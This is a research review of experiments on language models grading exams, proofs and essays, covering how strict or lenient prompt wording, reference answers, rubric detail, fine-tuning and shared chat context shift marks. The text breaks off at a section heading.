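None of the 27 prompts in the psychology experiment included an instruction about how strict to be or when to give partial credit. Adding one such sentence can change marks far more than any of the prompt changes tested in that experiment. The main evidence comes from *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a study at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia in which language models graded two computer-science exams under hundreds of combinations of model and prompt.

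### A strict preamble on a computer-vision exam

In the first exam, 570 students wrote code for tasks such as classifying images. The three questions that counted were worth 35 points. Graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and the two members of each pair marked the same scripts independently. Their marks differed by 2.61 points on average, which is the human baseline for this exam. The average difference within individual pairs ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points.

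The researchers tested 171 configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings. The usual prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the marks for each task. The researchers treat its opening, "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", as neutral. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest MAE of any model on the full set of scripts, at 1.64 points. The comparison with 2.61 somewhat favours the model, because it uses the average of two graders' marks, which is less noisy than either grader's marks. Gemini also did better in a fairer test that compared it with each grader separately.

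The researchers then replaced the opening line with three harsher sentences. The first was "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." The second told the model to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the rubric still awarded partial credit.

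All 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became less accurate. For fourteen of them, the mean absolute error rose past 8 points, the researchers' limit for usable grading and about three times the human baseline. That limit is somewhat arbitrary, and one of the other three models stayed within it by only 0.08 points, but most of the changes were large. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero. GLM-4 9B gave an average of 0.56 points, compared with about 26 from human graders.

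Larger models did not reliably stay in the usable range. The MAE of GLM-4.5 Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The two largest models stayed in the range, but both belong to the Qwen family, so size may not be the reason. Most of the open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer Gemma 4, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of scripts, also left the range, with its MAE rising from 4.29 to 10.10.

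The closed models, available only through their developers' services, all stayed within the range on this exam but still marked lower. The table shows this for the five models that graded all the scripts with both prompts.

| Model | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict | Bias, neutral | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | −0.82 | −2.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | −1.65 | −4.25 |
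| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | −1.78 | −5.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | −3.24 | −5.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | −4.45 | −6.81 |

The preamble lowered the average student's mark by between 1.3 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader under the neutral prompt, seems to have been affected too. On roughly the first 100 students, its MAE rose from 1.23 to 4.23, above the human baseline of 3.43 for those scripts. A grader that stays in the usable range is therefore robust only in a weak sense.

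Some of this extra severity may come from the model following the instruction as written. The human graders never received the strict preamble, and they would probably have marked lower if they had. The experiment measures how far the preamble moves a model away from the original rubric, not whether the model followed the preamble. But following the preamble can't explain the worst cases, since no reasonable reading of it gives zero to students whose work both human graders considered correct.

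### Which sentence does the damage

To separate the effects of the preamble's parts, Habibullah and colleagues tested three open-weight models, keeping the "HARSH" opening and adding the other two sentences separately and together. The cells give the MAE in points out of 35.

| Prompt opening | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
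| "HARSH" sentence only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| With the minimum-score sentence | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| With the no-partial-credit sentence | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| With both | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

Calling the assistant harsh added less than two points to any model's error. Adding only the ban on partial credit made Mistral and Llama give zero to almost everyone. The minimum-score sentence harmed Qwen's grading more than the ban did, so deleting only the third sentence, the ban, would not make the preamble safe for a teacher to use.

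The researchers kept these two harsh rules and changed the adjective to "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR". Across five models, the choice of adjective changed the MAE by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Mistral's MAE was still 25.05 when the prompt combined a "FAIR" teaching assistant with the two rules. Two other preambles, which asked for rigour or exactness without either rule, each pushed only two of 13 open-weight models out of the usable range.

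That comparison, however, leaves out the original adjective, "HARSH", which produced larger errors than the other three when combined with the same rules. GLM-4 32B had an MAE of 9.66 with "HARSH" and between 6.41 and 7.43 with the others, which would have kept it in the usable range. On the second exam, Mistral's MAE was 17.3 with "HARSH" and 8.6 with "FAIR". A harsh tone seems to matter little by itself but can increase the error that a harsh rule causes.

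The ban on partial credit was also hard to apply correctly. It covers only tasks that do not run, but the experiment neither ran the students' code nor gave the models its output, so the models had to guess from the text whether each program worked. The researchers did not check these guesses, so some zeros may reflect a wrong guess, while others come from treating the sentence as a general ban.

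A prompt can also make a grader stricter without mentioning strictness. When the researchers removed the reference solution from the neutral prompt, Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking 1.8 points too low on average to marking 3.3 points too high. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had been marking 7.4 points too low, and its MAE fell from 7.49 to 3.12. In its explanations, it had often penalised harmless differences from the reference solution, such as different variable names. On the second exam, removing the solution barely changed Qwen's accuracy and made Flash-Lite much less accurate.

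### Three forms of failure

Models with similar mean absolute errors (MAE) under the strict preamble often erred in different ways. Gemma 3 27B had an MAE of 11.55 and gave no student a zero on the first question. GLM-4 32B had a lower MAE, 9.66, but gave 273 of the 570 students a zero on that question.

Habibullah and colleagues sorted 19 runs with the strict preamble by what happened to students who scored zero on the first question. In five runs, the model usually gave those students zero on the second question as well. These models had partly or completely stopped grading. In nine runs, including the only two by Gemini models, the model rarely gave zero on the first question and marked lower throughout.

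In the remaining five runs, the model gave many students zero on the first question but awarded most of them marks on the second. For two of these models, the researchers read the explanations for the zeros. In 20 per cent of the zeros from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 43 per cent of those from Qwen3-Coder 30B, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had supposedly earned. The marks listed averaged between 2.6 and 2.8 points.

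In the most extreme case, both human graders had given a student 12 out of 12. The model's explanation described most of the work as correct, criticised one step and a missing bonus task, and itemised marks adding up to 10, but the model returned a score of 0. A program that collected only the scores would record a fail, even though a teacher reading only the feedback would think the model had applied the rubric. Comparing the itemised marks with the score would catch this error, but most of the zeros came with no such contradiction.

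### Why a conflict between instructions is not a full explanation

The preamble forbids partial credit and the rubric awards it, a conflict of the kind described earlier. The model could have produced the contradictory output by following one instruction in its explanation and the other in its score. This explanation fits the five runs with selective zeros. It fits the other runs less well, because giving everyone zero, or marking everything slightly lower, shows no sign of a conflict between two instructions.

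To test whether the breakdown of marks clashes with the ban on partial credit, the researchers removed the breakdown, which should have made grading more accurate if the two conflicted. Instead, under the strict preamble, all five models they tested became less accurate, by 0.15 to 6.42 points. Under the neutral prompt, removing the breakdown raised the MAE by at most 0.85, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause.

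One possible reason is that the breakdown gives the model a list of small marks to add up, which makes a zero less likely, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The rubric itself also stayed in the prompt, so the conflict was weaker but still present. On the second exam, removing the breakdown hurt two of the five models and made almost no difference to the others. The conflict may still contribute to some of the selective zeros, but it would be a mistake to resolve it by giving the model less of the marking scheme.

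Having the models grade each line of the marking scheme in a separate call did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested this on the first 100 scripts with four of the worst-affected models, keeping the strict preamble. Llama gave zero on every line. Mistral and Qwen improved by about one point and remained unusable. Only GLM-4 32B returned to the usable range, with an MAE of 5.01, compared with 2.24 under its neutral prompt.

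A second repair worked, but only by cancelling the effect of the strictness instruction. The model graded each answer once with the strict prompt and once with the neutral one, and a third call with the neutral opening resolved any differences between the two grades. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of the neutral prompt, but this took three calls, where deleting the strict preamble would have taken one.

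### When the same preamble improves the marks

The second exam came from an introductory AI course at the same university. It had three questions on machine learning and about 65 points, and 1,038 students took it. The human baseline was 5.13 points. The researchers ran 162 configurations and scaled the limit of the usable range to match, setting it at an MAE of 15.7.

This time, the strict preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Four left the usable range, including Llama 3.1 8B, which again gave every student zero. The signed bias shows that 15 of the 17 models marked this exam too high under the neutral prompt. The preamble lowered their marks, which in seven cases brought them closer to the human marks, so these improvements don't show that strictness suits this exam.

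Qwen3-Coder 30B is a clear example. The preamble lowered its average mark by about 12 points on both exams.

| Exam | Bias, neutral | Bias, strict | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points) | −2.70 | −14.91 | 4.50 | 14.91 |
| Introductory AI (65 points) | +10.44 | −1.55 | 11.12 | 5.58 |

On the first exam, the model was already marking slightly too low, so the 12-point drop increased its error. On the second, it had been marking too high by about the same amount, so the drop cancelled the bias. The preamble doesn't mention that bias, and the teacher would have had to know its size in advance to choose an instruction that offset it. Across the models that kept grading, the more a model over-marked under the neutral prompt, the more the preamble tended to reduce its error (a correlation of −0.73 between the original bias and the change in error).

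Instructions to be lenient can likewise improve accuracy by happening to offset a model's existing bias. A lenient preamble reduced GPT-5.4's MAE on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69 because the model had been marking too low. On the second exam, the same preamble raised GPT-5.4's MAE from 4.30 to 8.30 and Gemini Flash-Lite's from 7.53 to 17.86, which made Flash-Lite the only closed model to leave the usable range on either exam.

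A strict prompt that improves agreement on one exam could therefore do considerable harm if reused on the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay grading, agreement also changed along with severity in four of five comparisons between versions of a model. Reporting the bias alongside the MAE for each prompt and exam shows whether an improvement comes from a shift in the average mark.

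### Training on the human marks

Habibullah and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They trained on about 3,900 examples from the two exams, each pairing one student's answer to one question with the average of the two human marks. They set aside 114 students from the first exam and 208 from the second for testing.

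They trained five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models' average MAE fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. The human graders differed by 2.83 and 5.19 points on the same scripts. In the paired test above, the trained models agreed with the human graders better than the graders agreed with each other in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and about equally well in the tenth.

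The strict preamble also lost nearly all its effect. Before training, it raised the MAE of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B on the first exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, the model's MAE was 1.89 with the neutral prompt and 1.85 with the strict one. None of the three severe preambles raised any trained model's MAE by more than 0.32 points on either exam. The lenient preamble still raised the MAE of Qwen3-Coder 30B by up to 1.81 points.

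This stability is a drawback if the teacher wants to change the marking policy. A model that gives the same marks regardless of the preamble would probably also ignore a legitimate new rule, such as giving no marks for code that doesn't run. The trained models seem to have learned how these graders mark, and the prompt now has less influence on the marks.

The best results also come from new students answering questions the models had seen in training. Models trained on only one exam improved on the other, but by less. Their average MAE was 3.57 on the first exam and 5.36 on the second, both slightly worse than the human baseline. A department without two human marks for hundreds of scripts would find it much easier to remove the harmful sentences than to train a model.

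### A baseline and a liberal policy for a mathematics exam

Teachers may not notice that a prompt is too strict if it never uses a word like "harsh". *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* compared two grading policies on 28 scripts from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam with seven questions on topics such as proofs, probability and algorithms. Six model configurations marked the scripts under both policies with the same rubrics.

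The baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. In practice, the models took marks off for missing justifications, ambiguous notation and unsupported claims. The liberal policy let the model give partial credit for valid mathematical ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect. Under the published prompt template, however, the model "must not infer reasoning that is not present".

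Each cell gives the result under the baseline policy, then under the liberal one. The correlation is between the model's exam totals and the human ones.

| Model | MAE per question | MAE on exam total | Correlation of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48, 1.88 | 12.66, 8.00 | 0.58, 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50, 2.01 | 12.46, 8.16 | 0.01, 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22, 1.89 | 14.70, 11.79 | 0.38, 0.41 |
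| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29, 1.87 | 15.96, 11.25 | 0.46, 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52, 2.02 | 16.29, 11.14 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49, 2.11 | 18.39, 13.75 | 0.46, 0.44 |

The liberal policy reduced every model's error. This suggests that whoever marked the exam followed a rule closer to that policy and gave credit for a sound idea despite untidy notation. The models had the rubric under both policies, so the rubric alone had not conveyed this convention.

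The evidence for that particular rule is weaker than the fall in error suggests. The paper reports no signed bias, but its figures show that most of the baseline errors were in the same direction. An average error of 2.29 points on seven questions adds up to about 16 points, and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's error on the exam total was also about 16, so its errors on different questions hardly ever cancelled. (The figures are not fully consistent, since Claude Sonnet's error on the total is larger than its errors on the questions appear to allow.) The researchers describe the baseline marks as too harsh, so almost any instruction that raised them would have reduced the error, whether or not it matched the instructor's reasoning.

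Under the liberal policy, the models' correlation with the human marks, averaged over the seven questions, changed by only −0.02 to +0.05, depending on the model. It should have risen more if the policy had led the models to credit the same answers as the instructor. The policy seems mainly to have raised the marks, much as the strict preamble lowered them at KAUST. The large fall in the correlation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals may be chance, because with only 28 scripts a correlation of this size is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

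With the policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 2.50 to 1.18 on the fifth question but rose from 2.61 to 2.93 on the seventh. A separate rule for each question might have kept the improvement on the fifth without the added error on the seventh.

The researchers added the liberal policy after noticing that the baseline was too harsh, and they did not test it on a new set of scripts. They also had no second, independent human mark, so another instructor at the same university might have agreed more closely with the baseline. The result does not support lenient prompts in general, because a liberal policy would probably make the marks worse where models already give flawed work too much credit. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* found a mild version of this problem for handwritten solutions.

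### Where instructions about severity have room to act

Instructions about severity seem to matter less when graders cannot give partial credit. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small open-weight models whether answers to questions with a known solution were correct or incorrect. They gave the best of these models six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55 per cent. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so small size alone does not make a model vulnerable to such instructions. The comparison with KAUST is loose, however, because the personas were worded differently from KAUST's instructions and Laddha and colleagues tested them only on their most accurate judges.

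Partial credit leaves a model much more to decide. In the better of two sets of results in *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), an AI grader gave partial credit to 86 per cent of the answers that had received it from human examiners, but it matched the examiners' exact mark on only about 33 per cent of them.

The procedure for deciding partial marks can also affect how harshly a model grades. In *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, Memon and Mohamed (2025) had GPT-4 mark short Java programs both by applying the rubric directly and by first correcting the program, then deducting marks according to the number and kind of corrections. The average marks out of 10 were as follows.

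| Quality of the program | Human graders | Rubric applied directly | Corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.27 | 3.20 | 4.25 |
| Moderate | 5.68 | 6.12 | 6.73 |
| Good | 7.83 | 7.54 | 8.99 |

The model gave higher marks at every level when it corrected the program before marking it. It may have started from full marks and deducted for the faults it found, like the physics instructors who took off points only for a definite mistake. Any fault it overlooked would then not have lowered the mark. Memon and Mohamed conclude that this method matches human graders better on moderate and good programs, but in their averages direct marking is closer to the human marks in all three groups.

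The two prompts differ in the whole grading procedure, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an instruction about partial credit. The experiment also used programs written by another model, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to grade than those of real students. Still, having a grader deduct marks from a perfect score can change how generous it is, even if the prompt does not tell it to be strict or lenient.

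## Experiments on how much of the rubric the model is given

In the experiments on strictness, researchers mostly kept the rubric in the prompt and changed the instructions around it. Others have changed the rubric itself by removing parts, shortening it or rewording it, and their results seem to conflict. Corsi and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the full rubric at three universities, whereas Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found that models agreed better with instructors on the Linux exam when the prompt included a rubric. Much of the conflict arises because researchers define the rubric differently. Some remove the reference answer along with the criteria, and others leave it in.

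### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed the criteria and the official answer in separate steps. Six inexpensive graders (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) marked AI models' answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. On twelve of the questions, they marked the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with only the question. The full rubric normally consisted of the official answer and a set of criteria with defined levels.

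| | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability across graders | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Spread between answers, as a share of the full-rubric spread | 100% | 114% | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Average scores rose by 1.6 per cent of full marks, and the gap between the harshest and most generous grader on a typical answer widened from 12.2 to 14.5 per cent. Removing both the criteria and the official answer raised scores by 7.4 per cent of full marks and made the graders much less reliable.

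Reliability here is a version of the intraclass correlation from the Linux exam study. It can fall because graders disagree more or because they give every answer a similar mark, and Lin found both. The spread in the table is the median across the five questions where grading with the full rubric had clearly separated the answers.

The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether a grader could work out the answer itself. The graders still separated good and bad answers to a mathematics question and a civics question as well as before. On questions where they could only check an answer against the official one, the spread between good and bad answers fell to about a third. Reasoning effort had barely mattered with the full rubric, but it mattered more without the official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from its full-rubric marks by 14.3 per cent of full marks at low effort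 and 11.4 per cent at high effort. Lin ran this test only with the cheaper graders, so a stronger model might be less affected.

Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the rubric's effect. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the models' marks stayed consistent without the criteria. No human marked the answers, so it does not show whether the marks matched an examiner's. The answers were also strong, with the six sets averaging between 79 and 93 per cent of full marks in the main study, so there was little of the partly correct work for which criteria and levels matter most. The exam boards publish no official answer for three of the twelve questions, all writing tasks, so those questions cannot show what an official answer contributes.

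### Marking schemes for competition proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for mathematical proofs. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Each problem had a reference solution and a marking scheme that divided the points among steps. One scheme, for example, gives 2 points for a particular counting argument and caps the score at 3 if the proof stops there. Six models then scored proofs with both documents, one of them, or neither. The cells give the MAE in points.

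| Model | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

For every model, the marking scheme alone reduced the error more than the reference solution alone. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3. It raised the average score each of the six models gave, and five of them were already scoring too high or began to.

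Without either document, o3 scored weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high. It gave strong proofs, worth 5 to 7, about 0.8 points less than it did with both documents. Removing the documents therefore compressed the range of scores. Without them, o3 called one proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that a central inequality failed and gave the same proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores differed most between the two conditions, and 80 per cent combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

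As in Lin's study, guidance mattered more when the grader could not solve the problem. Without guidance, o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on problems it had failed to prove. However, these may be largely the same cases as the weak proofs, since hard problems produce more weak proofs.

Several differences could explain why the marking scheme mattered more here and the official answer mattered more in Taiwan. A language model wrote each marking scheme from the reference solution, so the scheme already contained the solution's main steps. The reference solution doesn't show how much credit an incomplete proof should get, and many of these proofs earned partial credit. The human experts whose grades were used to measure agreement had also used the same marking schemes.

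Much of the benefit comes from the grader and the experts using the same scheme. Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking schemes with new ones, which either the same model or o3 had written from the same instructions. With the reference solution also in the prompt, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20. The error with the reference solution alone was 1.33, so the replacement removed between half and two-thirds of the error reduction from adding the experts' scheme. A department could see the same loss if it rewrites its rubric for the model while the human graders keep the original.

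### How a grader with the full scheme penalised trivial gaps

Ma and colleagues' best configuration, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3, which is given the reference solution and the marking scheme each time. Even so, it sometimes marked skipped routine steps in the model-written proofs as serious faults, though students usually skip such steps too. It scored 12.2 per cent of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8 per cent more than a point too high.

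Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which the grader had made large errors, to find the causes. One cause of low scores was that the grader demanded justification for steps that human graders considered trivial. It treated an omitted step or small slip as a break in the argument, then treated everything that depended on it as unproven. One geometry proof used a valid coordinate method but mislabelled a point, and the grader judged all the later claims about angles and lines unjustified. Human graders would have given high partial credit because the main argument was sound.

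A marking scheme that awards points step by step can increase this kind of loss. One flaw may keep a proof from earning several points and also trigger a separate deduction for a major error, so a proof with real progress can score 0. Ma and colleagues also found cases of this double penalty. Some of the harshness may come from the schemes themselves, since reviewers found that early versions deducted points for minor calculation errors despite instructions not to. But the human experts had the same schemes and could treat them as a guide instead of a checklist.

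Instructions on how closely to follow the scheme had a smaller effect than the scheme itself. Strict instructions to penalise any departure from the scheme raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.10 but lowered Gemini's from 1.34 to 1.23. Gemini had been scoring too high, so its improvement resembles the offsetting biases at KAUST. The strict instructions also made all three models tested slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem.

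### When the prompt always includes a model answer

Changing the rest of the prompt may matter little if the model answer stays in it. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) used a detective board game to test reasoning and needed an automated grader for the written solutions. They wrote sample answers, which five people graded from 0 to 3 and GPT-4.1 graded with five versions of a prompt. The people agreed with each other on 88.6 per cent of grades.

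| Prompt version | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|
| Marking scheme, marked examples, full story of the solution | 86.5% |
| The same material in a different order | 85.2% |
| Without the full story of the solution | 85.5% |
| Model-written rubric in place of the scheme and examples | 86.8% |
| The same, but with a rubric written without the full story | 87.4% |

Agreement differed by at most about two percentage points between versions, and reordering the material lowered it slightly more than removing the story did. Prompt content had little effect in this experiment, but the researchers never removed the content most likely to matter. Every version contained the question, a short model answer, and either a marking scheme or a rubric based on marked examples. The scale was also easy to apply to such answers, since a 2 means that most elements are present and a 3 means that all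 are.

Results from the computer-vision exam at KAUST were similar. When Habibullah and colleagues removed either the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks from the neutral prompt, Gemini Flash-Lite's error changed by at most 0.12 points out of 35. Removing the reference solution raised the error by about 0.8 points. They kept the rubric in the prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing it.

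A reference answer can also cause errors, because a grader may credit the student with its content. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced pupils' science answers with the single word "solution". Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, still marked 4.6 per cent of these as correct and another 5 per cent as partially correct. One of its explanations included praise for the student's comparison of the masses of two liquids, an argument that appeared only in the reference answer. This is an extreme version of the over-reading described earlier, but removing the reference answer would not be a good solution if it made the other marks less accurate.

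### More levels, less agreement

Deng and colleagues also tested how finely a model can grade. They used SciEntsBank, a public collection of short science answers with human labels, and had the same model sort answers into two, three or five categories. Accuracy fell from 76 per cent with two categories to 57 per cent with five. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as QWK does, but treats every disagreement as equally serious, fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

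Some fall in accuracy is unavoidable, since there are more ways to be wrong with five categories. Kappa also fell, which suggests that chance doesn't fully explain the drop. The model often confused "correct" with "partially correct" and often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how much better people would have done.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of categories from the effect of how well the prompt defines them. The published prompts name the categories but never define them. With five categories, the model had only the names to distinguish "contradictory", "irrelevant" and "non domain", and no description of how complete an answer must be to count as correct. Confusing "contradictory" with "irrelevant" would also lower the reported agreement, though many teachers would give both answers zero.

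Other data give some support to the idea that graders agree more easily when there are fewer levels. On questions with only two possible marks, Lin's graders differed by 1.9 per cent of full marks on a typical answer, compared with 9.2 per cent where a single criterion had three or more levels. But the two sets contained different questions, and graders with two options agree easily when most answers are clearly right or wrong. Reducing the number of levels can also remove partial credit, which may make the marks less useful even if graders agree more.

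### Shorter rubrics and different wording

A short rubric can work about as well as a long one for grading essays. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models mark 12,100 essays by English learners. The prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. The summary describes each level in one line, and the line for a 3 includes "Covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity."

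Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B agreed with human ratings slightly better with the full rubric than with the summary, by less than 0.01 in QWK. GPT-4o mini did equally well with both. All three did better with either rubric than with none. But Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the human ratings as the rubric became longer, because it gave higher marks. Yoshida suggests that longer prompts may weaken some models' reasoning or their ability to follow instructions. A later Gemini Flash model also did worse with the full rubric in the psychology experiment, but two cases are too few to show that Gemini Flash models do this in general.

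The human ratings had only three levels, and Yoshida counted both a 4 and a 5 as "high", so the test could not detect whether the full rubric helped models tell those marks apart. The comparison with no rubric may also be unfair, because Yoshida's conversion treats a 3 as the middle rating, which the prompt without a rubric did not specify. The printed template also refers to "the rubric below" and to samples rated by experts, although one version had no rubric and the template has no place for samples.

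Adding detail helps only if the detail matches what human graders look for. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, compared ways of wording its grading criteria. Short examples inside each criterion brought a model's judgements closer to human ones. But when a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 20 per cent. One likely reason is that the model added requirements the human judges had not applied. The model-written rubrics in the detective game did not reduce agreement, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had marked examples to work from.

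The rubric's tone may also matter, though the evidence is slight. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash score ten American history essays from 0 to 6. With the original rubric, the models matched the human score about 74 per cent of the time. A version that described strengths raised the average score by 0.2 points relative to the human scores, and one that described deficits lowered it by 1.2.

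Pol and Xie used a text-similarity measure to check that the versions kept the same meaning. This kind of measure can miss small changes that affect marking. "Gives two pieces of evidence" and "fails to give two pieces of evidence" are worded similarly, but the second directs attention to faults and could shift the burden of proof, as it does among physics instructors. The study used only ten essays, so its result is a reason to test a reworded rubric before using it, but not a reliable estimate of how much marks will change.

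### The same rubric with different context

Marks can also change when the rubric stays the same. In the study of 50 bioscience essays, Kay and colleagues used the same seven-criterion rubric under four conditions. The table shows how far the models' average overall mark differed from the human average of 66.1, and how much narrower the spread of their marks was, measured as the standard deviation averaged over the criteria.

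| Condition | GPT-4o, average | GPT-5.1, average | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rubric and essay only | +1.2 | −3.6 | 2.9 and 3.5 |
| B: rubric, with all the essays in one continuous chat | +7.1 | +7.3 | 5.3 and 5.8 |
| C: human marks added | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| D: human marks and feedback added | +5.2 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |

The largest change came from putting the essays in one chat. GPT-5.1's average rose by almost 11 points between conditions A and B, more than a full degree class, although the rubric and essays were the same. Both models also bunched their marks more tightly in condition B. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models adjusted their standard as they read more essays, but they did not check whether marks rose over the sequence. A teacher who pastes one essay after another into the same chat is therefore using a different grading prompt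 for each student, because each prompt includes the earlier essays and their marks.

Adding human marks did not reliably correct the averages. In condition D, GPT-4o's average mark was still more than 5 points too high, further from the human average than when it had only the rubric. The models' marks were also more compressed than in condition A, even though the models could have used the human marks as a guide to how widely to spread their own.

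### Whether checkable content explains the pattern

These mixed results may arise because models apply a rubric more reliably when it states content they can check, such as a required step or a specific error, than when it describes quality in words like "good" and "excellent". Kay and colleagues propose a similar explanation for compression. They argue that a human marker learns from experience what separates "excellent" from "outstanding", while a model has only the words. They did not test a rubric with more concrete descriptions.

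The contrast between the Linux rubric's list of deductions and the universities' general descriptions of degree classes fits this explanation. The proof experiment is stronger evidence, because the marking schemes improved both the models' average marks and their ranking of the proofs. Ma and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put the proofs of a problem in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. With the marking scheme alone, tau rose from 0.10 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.21 to 0.38 for GPT-4o. A scheme that only showed the models where marks usually fall would not have improved their ranking.

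An experiment on essays also provides some support. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed rubric with a generic one for the same set of school essays, and Llama 4's QWK with the human scores fell from 0.638 to 0.561. This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test, but a detailed essay rubric still relies on judgements about qualities such as organisation. The result therefore suggests that specific descriptions work better than vague ones, which is a weaker claim than one about checkable content.

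Other results fit less well. The essay rubric in Yoshida's experiment describes quality in general terms, yet it improved agreement for three of the four models, and cutting four-fifths of its text barely reduced that agreement. The rubric may have helped by showing the models what each score meant. Yoshida reports only QWK, which can rise either because a model ranks essays better or because it uses the scale better, so the data cannot confirm this explanation.

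The results for the bioscience essays suggest the opposite. Kay and colleagues expected the models to do best on criteria such as content and the use of citations, which seem the easiest to check. But the models' average marks differed substantially from the human ones for content and academic quality, and were closer for the more reflective parts of the assignment. Matching an average is a weak test, and the rubric may have described content vaguely. Still, models evidently don't always mark factual-sounding criteria as humans do. Hardy's informal trials with character traits are another exception, since fuller instructions about what counted as a trait changed little.

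The main difficulty is that the type of rubric usually varies with the type of task. Rubrics for exams with definite answers list checkable content, while rubrics for essays describe quality. Models may agree better with humans on exams because the answers are easier to judge. In Lin's writing tasks, for example, the graders gave the six models' essays nearly identical marks whether they had a rubric with as many as 26 levels or no rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart, and there is no way to know which without human marks.

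A better test would keep the essays and the human marks fixed and compare two rubrics of similar length, one listing features a grader can point to in the text and the other describing the same levels in general words. The human graders would also need to mark with both versions. Otherwise, the version closer to the rubric they had used would have an advantage, as the experts' own marking schemes did in the proof experiment.

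## Tests of which criteria the model applies

A model can agree closely with human marks while applying different criteria. It might give the dye answer the same 2 points as a teacher, but only because the answer contains "hot" and "quicker". Comparing marks reveals this only if the sample includes a student who uses the same words in a wrong explanation. Some researchers have therefore tried to examine the criteria themselves, and the most direct way is to ask the model to state them.

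### Asking the model to write the rubric

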